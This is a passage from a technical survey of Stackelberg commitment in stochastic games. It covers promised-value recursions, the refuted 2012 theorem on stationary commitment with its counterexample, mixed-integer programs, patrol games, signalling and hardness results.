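Their central concept is self-generation. A set of payoff vectors is self-generating if the players can obtain each vector in it by combining current actions that nobody wants to change with promises from the same set. Every vector in a bounded self-generating set is an equilibrium payoff of the repeated game. In the endless café game, the payoffs of 20 from always meeting at the good café and 10 from always meeting at the bad one form such a set, since each comes from one more meeting and a promise of the same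 payoff.

The condition v(s) ∈ E(s, v) for stationary equilibria in general-sum games allows only one promise per state. A recursion on sets of promises generalises this condition and lets the players reward or punish what they have just observed. Abreu and colleagues also proved a "bang-bang" property, which simplifies the search because the players can restrict themselves to extreme promises.

The promises a leader can make depend heavily on whether it can commit. In the centipede, a leader who cannot commit can promise only 1 at move 3, and the recursion returns the backward-induction outcome. In an endless game, a leader without commitment may still keep a promise that lowers its current payoff to preserve a better future, but the leader's incentive constraint can only remove plans.

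### Carrying a weight instead of a promise

In *Recursive Contracts*, Marcet and Marimon (2019) developed an alternative that carries a weight on the follower's payoff. They study problems with forward-looking constraints, such as contracts with incentive constraints and models of optimal policy. Solutions to these problems do not satisfy the usual Bellman equation. Each constraint has a Lagrange multiplier, the rate at which tightening the constraint lowers the leader's payoff. The multipliers of past constraints add up to the weight μ that the leader must now place on the follower's payoff.

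Take the simple case in which the follower can leave at any time and get o(s). Write r_L and r_F for the payoffs when both players take the planned joint action a. The recursion is

V(s, μ) = min over λ ≥ 0 of max over a of [ r_L(s, a) + (μ + λ) r_F(s, a) − λ o(s) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′, μ + λ) ].

λ is the multiplier on the constraint that keeps the follower from leaving now. If the follower does not want to leave, λ is 0 and the weight does not change. The solution is a saddle point, a minimum in one variable and a maximum in the other. The leader starts with a weight of 0 and does not need to compute the deliverable sets beforehand.

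In the centipede, the only constraint is that going on at move 2 must bring the follower at least 2. With weight μ at move 3, stopping is worth 3 + μ and going on is worth 2 + 4μ. At move 2 the recursion therefore minimises

max { 3 + μ, 2 + 4μ } − 2μ.

The minimum is at μ = 1/3 and equals 8/3, the correct value.

The saddle-point equation does not always determine the plan. At μ = 1/3, stopping and going on are equally good at move 3, so every probability q solves the equation. If the leader takes q = 1, the follower gets only 1 at move 3 and would have stopped at move 2. If the leader takes q = 0, the follower goes on but the leader gets only 2. The economists Matthias Messner and Nicola Pavoni made this objection with their own example, in which the method found the true value but admitted some plans that were suboptimal or violated the constraints.

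Cole and Kubler, in *Recursive Contracts, Lotteries, and Weakly Concave Pareto Sets*, trace the difficulty to the shape of the frontier, the curve that relates the leader's payoff to the follower's. The weight is the negative of the curve's slope. If the curve is strictly concave, each slope occurs at only one point, so the weight determines the promise. At move 3 of the centipede, the curve is a straight line with slope −1/3, so the weight 1/3 fits every promise from 1 to 4.

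They reply by extending the method to frontiers with straight pieces, adding a lottery between the endpoints of each piece and recording its outcome in the state. In the centipede, the lottery picks w = 1 with probability 2/3 and w = 4 with probability 1/3, which gives the required average of 2 and reproduces the leader's best plan. The repair works by restoring information about the promise that the weight had lost.

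### Algorithms for long histories

A policy that depends on the whole history can be impossible to write down. With 3 states and 3 follower actions, more than a billion histories of states and actions can lead up to the tenth stage. Computer scientists have used promised values to avoid listing every history.

Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues (2023), in *Persuading Farsighted Receivers in MDPs*, consider a leader (the sender) who can influence the follower (the receiver) only through information. The sender commits in advance to a rule for recommending actions. At each of H steps, the sender observes something the receiver cannot see and recommends an action. The receiver decides whether to follow it, and the action taken affects both players' rewards and the next state.

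Earlier work mostly assumed a myopic receiver, for whom recommendations based on the current state and the sender's observation are good enough. Bernasconi and colleagues show that when the receiver looks ahead, such rules can be strictly worse than history-dependent ones. The sender must give more later to a receiver who passed up a good opportunity, but not to one who had no such opportunity, and under a rule based only on the current state and time, the sender has to treat both the same.

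For some fixed fraction of the optimal reward, it is NP-hard to compute a rule of this simpler kind that earns the sender that fraction, even if the receiver tolerates a small loss from obeying. The problem is easier if the rule can depend on history, because the sender can then summarise the history in a promise.

Their algorithm works backwards through a table with an entry for each state and promise. The entry is the reward the sender can get while giving the receiver at least the promised value, or −∞ if the sender cannot keep the promise. An "honesty" constraint replaces the usual promise-keeping constraint, requiring at least the promised value instead of exactly that value. The persuasiveness constraint requires that obeying be worth at least as much to the receiver as the best deviation, after which the sender gives no more recommendations.

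Bernasconi and colleagues round promises to a grid to keep the table finite. Rounding errors add up over the H steps, so a total tolerance of ε requires a grid spacing of ε/(2H). With 10 steps, rewards between 0 and 1 and ε = 0.1, the spacing is 0.005 and each state needs at most 2,001 promises. The resulting rule earns the sender at least the true optimum, but the receiver may lose up to ε by obeying.

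In *Stochastic Principal-Agent Problems*, Gan, Majumdar and colleagues (2023) treat a broader model in which both players may have private observations and both act. The agent reports an observation, and the principal then draws a joint action, carries out one part and recommends the other to the agent. For each step, Gan et al. compute the set of all payoff pairs (principal's, agent's) that the principal can induce, instead of a table of promises. This set depends on the history only through the last state and joint action.

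The computation starts at the end with the payoff pair (0, 0) and works backwards. A pair belongs to the current set if the principal can produce it with some choice of action probabilities and later payoff pairs. The later pairs must come from the sets already computed for the next step, and the agent must not be able to gain by lying or deviating. These conditions contain products of unknown probabilities and unknown promised payoffs. Gan and colleagues replace each product with a single new variable, which turns the membership test into a linear program.

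The exact sets can become too complicated to store, so the algorithm cuts each one with parallel lines at regular levels of the principal's payoff. It keeps the points where the lines meet the boundary, along with the best and worst points for the agent, and takes their convex hull. For any pair of payoffs in the exact set, the hull contains another that gives the agent the same payoff and the principal less by at most the spacing between two neighboring lines. The principal therefore loses at most ε in total, and the agent's incentives hold exactly. The running time is polynomial in 1/ε, the number of steps and the size of the model.

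The principal starts from the best pair in the first set. At each step, the principal solves one linear program, plays the resulting action probabilities, and carries forward the pair promised for what happened. The principal therefore never has to write out the full policy.

Both algorithms let the leader send recommendations. In the model of Gan and colleagues, the principal can use these to coordinate the agent's action with a simultaneous action that the agent has not yet seen. Their result therefore does not directly apply to a leader who can commit only to its own actions.

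### Promises in continuous time

Hernández, Hernández-Santibáñez and colleagues (2024), in *Closed-loop equilibria for Stackelberg games*, use the follower's continuation value as a state in continuous-time games. In their main example, the leader's effort α and the follower's effort β both raise a noisy output X. At the final time T, each player receives X minus the accumulated cost of their own effort, which accrues at rate c_L α²/2 for the leader and c_F β²/2 for the follower. Both players can base their decisions on the path of X but not directly on the noise.

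Let Y be the value promised to the follower. The leader chooses Y's starting level and a sensitivity Z, the amount Y moves per unit move in X. The follower raises effort until its marginal cost c_F β equals Z, or until effort reaches an upper limit. Z corresponds to the gap between the two promises in the employee example, which determined whether the employee worked.

At time T the promise must equal what the follower receives, so the leader must steer X and Y so that Y = X at that time, regardless of the noise. This is a stochastic target problem, and Hernández and colleagues prove that it has the same value for the leader as the original game. The leader's strategy in the original game may depend on the whole path of X, but in the new problem it needs only the current time and the current values of X and Y.

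The deliverable promises again have to be found separately. If the leader's effort can range from −A to A, they run from

X + (1/(2c_F) − A)(T − t) to X + (1/(2c_F) + A)(T − t).

With T = 1, X = 1, c_F = 1 and A = 10, the leader can initially promise the follower any value between −8.5 and 11.5. This range narrows steadily to X at the end. If the promise reaches either edge, the leader must act at full strength in one direction for the rest of the game. Inside the range, the leader's value satisfies a Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman equation, the continuous-time form of the Bellman equation, with boundary values from the two edges.

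Suppose also that c_L = 1 and that the follower's effort cannot exceed 3. If the leader's effort does not react to the output, the best commitment gives each player 2.5. If the leader could dictate both efforts, the leader would get 4.5 and the follower 0.5. In the numerical solutions, the leader's value with promises lies strictly between 2.5 and 4.5. It rises when A increases from 10 to 15, because a stronger leader can make a wider range of promises.

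The noise keeps this leader from getting 4.5. A leader who saw both the noise and the output could work out the follower's effort exactly and threaten to punish any effort below 3. Hernández and colleagues show that this threat gets the leader 4.5 in the example.

### When one promise is not enough

In all of these recursions, the leader must know how much the follower will get from the rest of the plan. A hidden action does not prevent the leader from knowing this if its effects end with the current period, because the follower's prospects are then the same whether or not the follower obeyed. If the effects last into later periods, a follower who deviated last period may value the rest of the plan differently from one who obeyed, and the leader cannot tell whether the follower deviated.

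Hidden saving is an example. An employee with secret savings depends less on next month's pay, and may both save and shirk. In *Repeated Moral-Hazard with Unmonitored Wealth*, Werning adds the agent's marginal utility to the promised value as a second state variable, and requires that the agent not want to save slightly more or less. This constraint covers only small changes in saving, so it does not by itself rule out larger deviations that combine saving with shirking.

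Gan and colleagues avoid lasting secrets by assuming "hindsight observability", which means that both players learn the true state and everything that happened in a step when it ends. Without this assumption their problem is PSPACE-hard, and so believed to lie outside NP, even if the principal sees everything and only the agent lacks information. Dibangoye and colleagues replace the single promise with credible sets, which track all the distributions over states and private histories that the follower's behaviour could have produced.

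With several followers, the state must include a promised value for each. A grid with 100 levels per promise has 100 points for one follower but ten billion for five. The method of Gan and colleagues runs in polynomial time for any fixed number of agents if each may have a small incentive to deviate. It is not known whether the method can be made exact, because cutting the set into slices preserves the incentives of only one agent. When the number of agents is not fixed, even a table of their payoffs grows exponentially with that number. For games with a more compact description, finding the best correlated equilibrium can be NP-hard even with one stage.

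## The 2012 theorem on stationary commitment and its counterexample

A recursion over promised values finds the leader's best commitment, but it adds a continuous variable to the state. A stationary policy needs only one probability distribution per state. Such policies are enough for a single decision-maker and for both players in Shapley's zero-sum games, and by Fink's theorem every discounted general-sum game has a Nash equilibrium in them. They are not always enough for a leader who commits. In *Computing Stackelberg Equilibria in Discounted Stochastic Games*, Vorobeychik and Singh (2012) stated a theorem that they are, but Vincent Conitzer found a counterexample with three states. Vorobeychik and Singh (2012) then reprinted the theorem in *Computing Stackelberg Equilibria in Discounted Stochastic Games (Corrected Version)* with the word "FALSE" next to it.

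### The original proof

In the model, the leader and the follower may have different discount factors, γ_L and γ_F, and the game starts in state s with known probability β(s). According to the theorem, every such game has a strong Stackelberg equilibrium in which the leader's policy is stationary and the follower's is stationary and deterministic.

The proof starts by observing, correctly, that a follower facing a stationary leader has a stationary, deterministic best response. Let π* be the stationary policy that gives the leader the highest payoff, and φ* the follower's best response to it. Vorobeychik and Singh considered a game in which the players may act freely at the current stage but must follow π* and φ* forever after. They argued that π* and φ* also solve this one-step game, so the leader cannot gain by departing from π* for a single stage.

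The last part is an induction. It takes any other pair of policies, which may depend on history, and replaces everything after stage T with π* and φ*. Because of discounting, this lowers the leader's discounted total by at most γ_L^T R/(1 − γ_L), where R is the leader's largest payoff. The induction then replaces the policies at stage T, then at stage T − 1, and so on back to the start. If none of these replacements lowers the leader's total, π* is as good as the original policy up to an error that vanishes as T grows.

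Vorobeychik and Singh say in a footnote to the corrected version that they made two mistakes. They assumed that some leader policy is optimal in every state, and they used backward induction even though the leader's policy links different stages.

The definition of π* implicitly assumes that one policy is optimal in every state. A single decision-maker always has such a policy, but a leader may not. In the centipede game, the leader's best commitment is to stop at move 3 with probability 2/3 if the game starts at move 1, but with probability 1 if it starts at move 3.

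The backward induction fails because it changes late stages while keeping the follower's earlier actions fixed, even though the follower chose those actions in anticipation of the late stages. As stated, the induction also covered pairs of policies in which the follower does not best-respond. One such pair, (U, R) in the leader-follower matrix from the first section, gives the leader a payoff of 4, while no commitment gives the leader more than 3.5.

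### Conitzer's counterexample

The game moves from state 1 to state 2 to state 3, whatever the players do, and stays in state 3, where neither player earns anything. Only the follower's action affects the payoffs in state 1, and only the leader's does in state 2. M is a large number and ε is a small positive one.

| State and action | Leader gets | Follower gets |
|---|---|---|
| State 1, follower plays L | −M | ε |
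| State 1, follower plays R | 0 | 0 |
| State 2, leader plays U | 0 | −M |
| State 2, leader plays D | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the leader commits to a stationary policy that plays U in state 2 with probability p. With discount factor γ, the follower gets ε − γpM from L and −γpM from R. L is better by ε for every p, so the follower plays L and the leader loses M. The leader can lower the follower's payoff in state 2, but the reduction is the same after L and R, so it doesn't affect the follower's choice in state 1.

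A leader who remembers the follower's action can commit to U after L and D after R. The follower then gets ε − γM from L and 0 from R, so it plays R when γM > ε, and the leader loses nothing. Since M can be arbitrarily large, the best stationary policy can be arbitrarily worse than the best policy.

The threat doesn't have to be harsh. With M = 100, ε = 1 and γ = 0.9, the follower gains 1 from L and would lose 90 if punished, so punishing L with probability 1/90 is enough if the follower breaks ties in the leader's favour.

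The induction fails at the last replacement. Suppose the leader threatens punishment and the follower plays R, which gives the leader 0. Let π* be "always D". Replacing the leader's action in state 2 with D doesn't change the leader's payoff, because the leader already plays D after R. Replacing the follower's action in state 1 then changes R to L, the best response to "always D", and the leader's payoff drops from 0 to −M. Vorobeychik and Singh had argued that such a replacement could only help, but the follower had played R only to avoid a punishment that the previous replacement removed.

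This example does not depend on the other mistake. Every stationary policy gives the leader −M from state 1 and 0 from state 2, so they are all optimal among stationary policies in every state.

### Forgetting and temptation

Punishing the follower in Conitzer's game does not reduce the leader's payoff, so the plan is still optimal for the leader when the time comes to carry it out. The punishing policy is not stationary, however, because state 2 is the same state whether the follower played L or R. If state 2 is split into two states, one for each action, the policy becomes stationary and the leader gets 0.

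The centipede game has the opposite problem. Only one history leads to move 3, so the leader's best plan is already stationary, but the leader wants to abandon it at move 3. Recording more history would not remove that temptation. A game can also have both problems. If punishing reduced the leader's payoff by 1 in Conitzer's game, the leader would need to remember what the follower did and would also be tempted not to punish.

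Promised values also solve the problem of forgetting. The value promised to the follower is −M after L and 0 after R, and it determines what the leader does in state 2.

Sometimes the leader must also remember a random draw. *Computing Stackelberg Equilibrium with Memory in Sequential Games* (2021) contains a game in which the leader has to offer the follower an average payoff of 5. The leader does this by randomizing evenly between two outcomes, which pay the leader and the follower (3, 4) and (1, 6). The follower moves again after the draw, so the leader has to remember the result to punish a follower who steers towards the wrong outcome. Three memory states are enough for the best commitment, and a leader without memory gets strictly less.

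The false claim still appears in some sources. The proceedings page for *Computing Stackelberg Equilibria in Discounted Stochastic Games* still has the old abstract, which says that stationary policies suffice. The slides for *Stochastic Stackelberg Games, with Applications to Adversarial Patrolling* (Vorobeychik, An and colleagues, 2012) state on one page that stationary policies may not suffice, but on the closing page that equilibria in such policies always exist.

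### Where stationary policies are enough

The theorem does hold for zero-sum games with a common discount factor, where Shapley's stationary policies are optimal and committing first changes nothing.

The common discount factor is essential. *Asymmetrically Discounted Stochastic Games* (Bahmani, Paul and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which every payment to one player comes from the other, but the leader's discount factor is 0.9 and the follower's is 2/3. A coin toss determines whether play starts in the leader's state or the follower's state. In the leader's state, the leader chooses between collecting 1 from the follower at every later stage and nothing. In the follower's state, the follower can end the game at no cost, or take 1 from the leader and pass play on to the leader's state.

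If play comes straight from the coin toss, the leader should always collect. If it comes through the follower's state, the leader can collect with probability at most 3/4, because otherwise the follower would have ended the game. A leader who remembers the route earns 6.33. A stationary leader must use the same probability for both routes and earns at most 5.32, by collecting with probability 3/4. Always collecting would earn only 4.05. The impatient follower cares more about taking 1 now than about losing later, so the players' interests are no longer exactly opposed and they can make deals.

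Stationary policies are also enough in team games, where both players have the same payoffs and the same discount factor. Vorobeychik and Singh prove this by imagining a planner who controls both players. The planner faces a Markov decision process, which has an optimal policy that is stationary and deterministic. The leader commits to its part of this policy, and the follower responds with the other part. If either the leader had a better commitment or the follower had a better response, the shared payoff would exceed the planner's optimum, which is impossible.

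Commitment also keeps the two friends from missing each other when both cafés are equally good, because once one friend is bound to go to one café, the other goes there too.

### Computing the best stationary commitment

Vorobeychik and Singh kept their algorithms in the corrected version, where they compute the best stationary commitment, though a non-stationary one may be better. They justify the restriction to stationary policies by noting that a general policy may have no finite description.

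Their exact method is a mixed-integer nonlinear program, which is an optimisation problem with some whole-number variables and some nonlinear constraints. Its variables are the leader's probabilities π(a | s), the follower's choices φ(b | s), and a value for each player in each state, V_L(s) and V_F(s). For player i, write

Q_i(s, π, b) = Σ π(a | s) [ r_i(s, a, b) + γ_i Σ p(s′ | s, a, b) V_i(s′) ]

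for the value of state s when the follower takes action b there. The program maximises Σ β(s) V_L(s), the leader's expected value at the start, under these constraints:

- π(a | s) ≥ 0 and Σ π(a | s) = 1. The leader's policy is a probability distribution in each state.
- φ(b | s) is 0 or 1, and Σ φ(b | s) = 1. The follower picks exactly one action in each state.
- 0 ≤ V_F(s) − Q_F(s, π, b) ≤ (1 − φ(b | s)) Z for every b, where Z is a large constant. By the left inequality, V_F(s) is at least as high as the value of every action. By the right one, it equals the value of the chosen action. Together they are the follower's Bellman equation.
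- V_L(s) − Q_L(s, π, b) ≤ (1 − φ(b | s)) Z for every b. The leader's value cannot exceed what the leader gets from the action the follower has chosen, and the maximisation pushes it up to that level.

For actions the follower does not choose, the term with Z loosens the upper limits so much that they have no effect. Bucarey, Della Vecchia and colleagues (2019), in *Stationary Strong Stackelberg Equilibrium in Discounted Stochastic Games*, note that setting Z to twice the follower's largest payoff divided by 1 − γ_F is enough for the follower's constraint. For payoffs between 0 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.95, this value is 40. The program breaks ties in the leader's favour without a separate rule because φ is one of the variables it optimises.

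When no stationary policy is best from every state, the best choice depends on the weights β(s), as Bucarey and colleagues found in experiments. Suppose the centipede game starts at move 1 with probability w and at move 3 otherwise. Stopping at move 3 with probability 2/3 is worth 8/3 from either start. Stopping there for certain is worth 1 from move 1 and 3 from move 3, or 3 − 2w on average. The best commitment is therefore to stop for certain when w is below 1/6, and to stop with probability 2/3 when w is above it.

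### Rounding the probabilities

The program is hard to solve because it multiplies unknown probabilities by unknown values. Vorobeychik and Singh therefore let each probability take only K fixed levels. A variable d is 1 if the leader uses a given level for a given action in a given state, and 0 otherwise. Exactly one level applies to each action, and the chosen levels in a state must add up to 1. A new variable can then replace each product of d and an unknown value, with linear constraints forcing it to equal 0 when d is 0 and the value when d is 1. This turns the problem into a mixed-integer linear program, for which good solvers exist.

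They also bound how much the leader can lose from rounding. Let δ be the largest possible distance between a probability and the nearest allowed level. In a one-shot game, the loss is at most δ times the largest column sum of the leader's absolute payoffs, where each column corresponds to one of the follower's actions.

The proof of this bound has a gap. It treats the optimal commitment as if one could round it and still get the same reply from the follower, and this isn't always possible. Here is a game that violates the bound, with the leader's payoff first:

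| | Follower: left | Follower: middle | Follower: right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader: U | 0, 2 | 1, 0 | 0, −2 |
| Leader: D | 0, −1 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |

If the leader plays U with probability p, the follower expects 3p − 1 from left, 0 from middle and 1 − 3p from right. Middle is a best response only at p = 1/3, where all three are equal, and the leader then gets 1. With the levels 0, 1/4, 1/2, 3/4 and 1, the leader always gets 0. According to the bound, the leader should get at least 0.75, since δ is 1/8 and the middle column adds up to 2. Using tenths or thousandths doesn't help, because neither set includes 1/3.

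This game is an extreme case. If some commitment makes the follower strictly prefer the action the leader wants, the leader can get as close to the optimum as desired by using a fine enough grid.

Vorobeychik and Singh compared the two programs on random games with two actions per player, a discount factor of 0.95 and five probability levels.

| | Leader's average payoff | Average time in seconds |
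|---|---|---|
| Nonlinear, 5 states | 9.83 | 375.26 |
| Linear with rounding, 5 states | 10.16 | 5.28 |
| Nonlinear, 6 states | 9.64 | 1,963.53 |
| Linear with rounding, 6 states | 11.26 | 24.85 |

The rounded program is over 70 times faster than the nonlinear solver and also finds better policies. It can do better because the nonlinear solver is not guaranteed to find the optimum, even with ten random restarts. The solver found a feasible solution in only 80% of the games. Vorobeychik and Singh first reported 10 games and then 100, with identical figures, so it is unclear how many games the averages cover.

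### Patrolling a harbour

In the main example, a single boat guards five targets in Newark Bay and New York Harbor. The state is the boat's location. At every stage the defender, who leads, moves the boat along an edge of a graph, while the attacker either waits or attacks one target. An attack on a target worth H gives the attacker H and the defender −H, unless the boat moves to that target at the same time, in which case both get 0. The game ends after an attack. Two targets share the highest value, and the boat cannot travel directly between them.

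The original paper varied the players' patience, with discount factors of 0.1, 0.75 and 0.999 for each. The defender's patience hardly affected the patrol. As the attacker became more patient, the boat spent more time at its base, although the base has no value to either player. The base is connected to both of the most valuable targets. As soon as the boat heads for one, the attacker can strike the other, so the defender keeps the attacker uncertain by staying within reach of both.

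Conitzer's counterexample does not apply directly to this game. The attacker's only action before the end is to wait, so the defender has nothing earlier to punish. But Vorobeychik and colleagues point out that stationary patrols can still be suboptimal if the attacker is much more patient than the defender. Suppose the attacker's discount factor is 0.99 and the defender's is 0.1, and the defender promises to leave a target worth 1 unguarded in the fourth round. The attacker values this at 0.99³, or about 0.97, and may decide to wait for it. The defender discounts the loss to 0.1³, or 0.001. A stationary policy cannot include this promise, because keeping it requires counting rounds.

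The corrected version drops the experiment with unequal patience and keeps one with a risk-averse attacker. In that experiment, both players have the same discount factor, but the attacker's payoff u becomes 1 − e^(−αu), where a higher α means more risk aversion. An attacker without risk aversion values a 50% chance of hitting a target worth 1 the same as a certain hit on a target worth 0.5. With α = 5, the 50% chance is worth about 0.50 and the certain hit about 0.92.

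Vorobeychik and Singh found that the defender should patrol more targets as α rises, which increases the attacker's uncertainty. The effect fades when the players are patient, because the attacker can wait until the defender's boat is committed and then strike without risk.

Patrolling problems are much easier to solve if the game is exactly zero-sum. The defender then only needs to minimize the attacker's best payoff, so the program doesn't have to track which option the attacker picks and needs no integer variables. Vorobeychik, An and colleagues report in *Computing Solutions in Infinite-Horizon Discounted Adversarial Patrolling Games* (2014) that this program clearly outperforms the one with rounded probabilities.

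### Signals to the follower

*Computing Optimal Strategies to Commit to in Stochastic Games* (Letchford, MacDermed, Conitzer and two co-authors, 2012), presented at the same conference, did not assume stationary policies and also let the leader send signals. The leader draws an action at random and tells the follower something about the draw before the follower moves.

In a one-shot game with one follower, signals do not help the leader. Each signal leads the follower to expect some mix of leader actions, and the leader could simply commit to whichever of these mixes is best. In a stochastic game signals can be worth a lot, but the leader has to send them at the right time. In one example the follower makes two decisions and then the leader makes one:

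| Decision | Leader gets | Follower gets |
|---|---|---|
| Follower stops at the first decision | 0 | 2 |
| Follower stops at the second decision | 2 | 1 |
| Follower goes on, leader plays U | 0 | 3 |
| Follower goes on, leader plays D | 0 | 0 |

The leader earns something only if the follower stops at the second decision. Suppose the leader will play U or D with equal probability, and reveals the choice after the follower's first decision but before the second. The follower then continues and gets 3 if the choice is U, or stops and gets 1 if it is D. The follower's average payoff is 2, the same as for stopping at the first decision, so with ties broken in the leader's favour the follower continues past that decision and the leader gets 1 on average.

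If the leader reveals the draw before the first decision, a follower who hears D stops right away and gets 2. If the leader reveals it only after the second decision, the follower expects 1.5 from continuing to the end, so he stops at the first decision. The leader gets 0 in both cases.

Letchford and colleagues also show that commitment can be valuable where signals are useless, and vice versa. In one game the leader gets 0.01 in the only equilibrium without commitment, even with signals, and 0.99 by committing to a single action. In another, a shared signal brings the leader 0.505 without commitment, while commitment without signals brings at most 0.02. The players in this second game must agree on one of two outcomes, and each prefers a different one. Choosing by a fair coin that both can see makes the game attractive enough for the follower to take part. Without a signal, the leader has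 to favour the follower's preferred outcome so heavily that the leader gets almost nothing. The small payoffs in both games can be made even smaller, so the ratio between the leader's two payoffs has no upper limit in either game.

### Memory and hardness

Letchford and colleagues wrote in December 2012 that stationary policies are "generally not optimal". Restricting the leader to stationary policies doesn't make the problem easy. The table shows how the difficulty of finding the leader's best commitment depends on how much of the past the leader can remember.

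| Leader's memory | With signals | Without signals |
|---|---|---|
| None (stationary policies) | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| A fixed number of rounds | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| Unlimited | Can be approximated efficiently | NP-hard |

The proof for stationary policies encodes a logical formula as a game. The formula is a list of clauses such as "x or not-y or z", and the problem is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to the variables satisfies every clause. The game has a state for each clause and each variable, and starts in a random clause's state. In each variable's state, the leader chooses true or false. The follower does what the leader wants in a clause's state only if the leader's later choice for one of the clause's variables makes the clause true. Since a stationary leader must make the same choice for a variable whichever clause came before, the leader can earn the full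 payoff of 1 exactly when the formula has a solution.

A leader who remembers the last h rounds could choose differently for each clause. To prevent this, Letchford and colleagues put h idle states in front of each variable, so the leader has forgotten the clause by the time they choose.

This trick fails if the memory is unlimited, so the paper instead uses the knapsack problem, which is to pick the most valuable set of items whose total weight stays below a limit. In the game, the leader gains the value of each item it includes, and the follower loses the item's weight. The follower can refuse to play and lose an amount equal to the weight limit, so the leader has to choose the most valuable set of items that the follower will still accept.

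Bahmani and colleagues found that stationary commitment stays NP-hard even if the payoffs are zero-sum, as long as the discount factors differ. Their proof uses 0.9 for the leader and 0.1 for the follower.

For the case with signals and unlimited memory, Letchford and colleagues adapted an existing algorithm, QPACE. Like the recursions on sets of promises, it keeps a set of possible payoff pairs for each state and repeatedly removes pairs that some player would refuse to accept. A leader who can commit will carry out any plan, so the only change is to delete the leader's incentive constraints. The algorithm describes each set by its boundaries in a fixed list of directions and solves one linear program per direction. The result contains every exact solution, and in any extra solutions the follower can gain at most a small, chosen amount by deviating.

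*Efficiently Solving Turn-Taking Stochastic Games with Extensive-Form Correlation* (Zhang, Cheng and Conitzer, 2024) later gave an exact polynomial-time algorithm for games in which the players take turns and the leader can send signals.

Letchford and colleagues ran their algorithm on random games, usually with five states and a discount factor of 0.9, and averaged the results over 1,000 games. They wanted to know how much of a leader's advantage comes from committing to plans the leader would otherwise break, and how much from being able to pick an equilibrium. They compared the results with the equilibrium that the players would reach under a standard bargaining rule, which favours equal gains for both.

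Most of the leader's advantage came from picking the equilibrium, especially at high discount factors. When the future matters a lot, players can enforce many outcomes by threatening each other, so commitment adds little to what the leader's favourite equilibrium already provides. The follower does worse as the discount factor rises, because the leader has more ways to force a path that suits only the leader. Adding actions also made commitment slightly less valuable, since the leader's payoff in the best equilibrium without commitment then tends to be closer to the leader's highest possible payoff.

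## Stage-by-stage equations for stationary commitment, 2018 to 2024

Vorobeychik and Singh's program for the best stationary commitment handles all states at once, and their solver was already slow with six states. In 2018, Bucarey, Ordoñez and colleagues, in *Solving strong Stackelberg equilibrium in stochastic games*, tried the method that works for Markov decision processes and Shapley's games, which is to guess the values, solve a small problem in each state, and repeat. They wanted stationary policies because a patrol rule that doesn't depend on the date is easy to explain to guards.

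### One leader-follower game per state

Let v_L and v_F be guesses at the leader's and the follower's values in each state. These guesses turn each state into a one-shot leader-follower game in which the leader commits for that stage only. The feedback recursion of the 1970s did the same, but it had a last stage to start from. The players' payoffs in the game's strong Stackelberg equilibrium become the next guesses at that state's values. To solve the game, one linear program for each follower action b finds the leader's best mixed strategy among those to which b is a best response. The leader then chooses the best of these strategies.

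Bucarey and colleagues call a pair of stationary policies a fixed-point equilibrium if the procedure returns its values unchanged.

A leader who makes a stationary commitment instead chooses the mixes for all states together, and the follower best-responds to the whole policy. Bucarey and colleagues say a stationary strong Stackelberg equilibrium exists if one such policy is best for the leader from every starting state. In the later version of their work, they write that earlier researchers had overlooked how the two concepts are related. The leader's values under the two can differ widely. In the centipede game, the equations give the leader 1 from the first move, while the best commitment, which is also stationary, gives 8/3.

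### A game that separates the two concepts

Bucarey and colleagues built a game with two states in which either solution can fail to exist. Here it is without an action in the final state that the follower never uses:

| State and actions | Leader gets | Follower gets | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry: leader mild, follower stays | 0 | 1 | Entry |
| Entry: leader mild, follower goes | 1 | 1 | Final |
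| Entry: leader harsh, follower stays | −1 | −2 | Final |
| Entry: leader harsh, follower goes | −2 | −2 | Final |
| Final: leader keeps | 2 | 0 | Final |
| Final: leader gives | −2 | 1 | Final |

Let the follower's discount factor be 1/2 and the leader's 1/4. At the fixed point, the leader is always mild in the entry state and always keeps in the final state. The final state is worth 2/(1 − 1/4) = 8/3 to the leader. The follower therefore stays in the entry state forever and collects 1 at each stage, for a discounted total of 2, while the leader gets 0.

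The leader can do better by being harsh in the entry state with probability 1/3. The follower then gets 1/3 × (−2) + 2/3 × 1 = 0 on average per visit, so staying no longer has an advantage and the follower goes. The leader also gets 0 on average in that stage, but moves on to the final state, which is worth 1/4 × 8/3 = 2/3 today.

The equations do not lead to this policy because they apply a new mix for one stage only and hold the follower's value of the entry state at 2. With that value, a follower facing the new mix gets 2/3 from staying and 0 from going, so would stay. But a leader with a stationary policy uses the new mix on every visit, which lowers the follower's value of the entry state from 2 to 0.

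Kudo and Akimoto (2024), in *Policy Iteration for Pareto-Optimal Policies in Stochastic Stackelberg Games*, proved that this happens in general. At a fixed point, the follower's policy is a best response to the leader's, but the leader's policy is optimal only against an imaginary follower whose view of the future doesn't depend on the leader's policy. Kudo and Akimoto found this imaginary follower difficult to interpret, and concluded that a fixed point does not guarantee good performance.

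If the leader's discount factor is 1/2, there is no fixed point at all. The final state is now worth 4 to the leader, and the values of the entry state go round in a cycle:

| Leader's and follower's values of the entry state | Play in the resulting stage game | New values |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 1 | Leader mild, follower stays | 1.5, 1.5 |
| 1.5, 1.5 | Leader harsh, follower stays | 1, −2 |
| 1, −2 | Leader mild, follower goes | 3, 1 |

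A follower who expects to do well in the entry state stays there, and the leader eventually prefers to be harsh to get out. Harsh treatment lowers the follower's value to −2, so the follower wants to leave. The leader then has no reason to be harsh, and the follower's value rises again. A best stationary commitment still exists, and it is the same as before. The leader is harsh with probability 1/3 and earns 4 from the final state and 2 from the entry state.

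An impatient leader has the opposite problem. With a discount factor of 1/8, a leader who starts in the entry state can persuade the follower to go by committing to give in the final state. The follower then gets 1 per stage whether or not it goes. The leader gets 1 now and loses 2 at every later stage, for a total of 5/7. Being harsh a third of the time would earn the leader only 2/7. But a leader who starts in the final state should keep, so no single policy is best from both states.

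| Leader's discount factor | Does a fixed point exist? | Is one stationary policy best from both states? |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1/5 | Yes | No |
| Between 1/5 and 1/3 | Yes | Yes, but it differs from the fixed point |
| Above 1/3 | No | Yes |

Bucarey and colleagues prove that if the starting state is given, a best stationary commitment for that state always exists.

### Why the contraction proof fails

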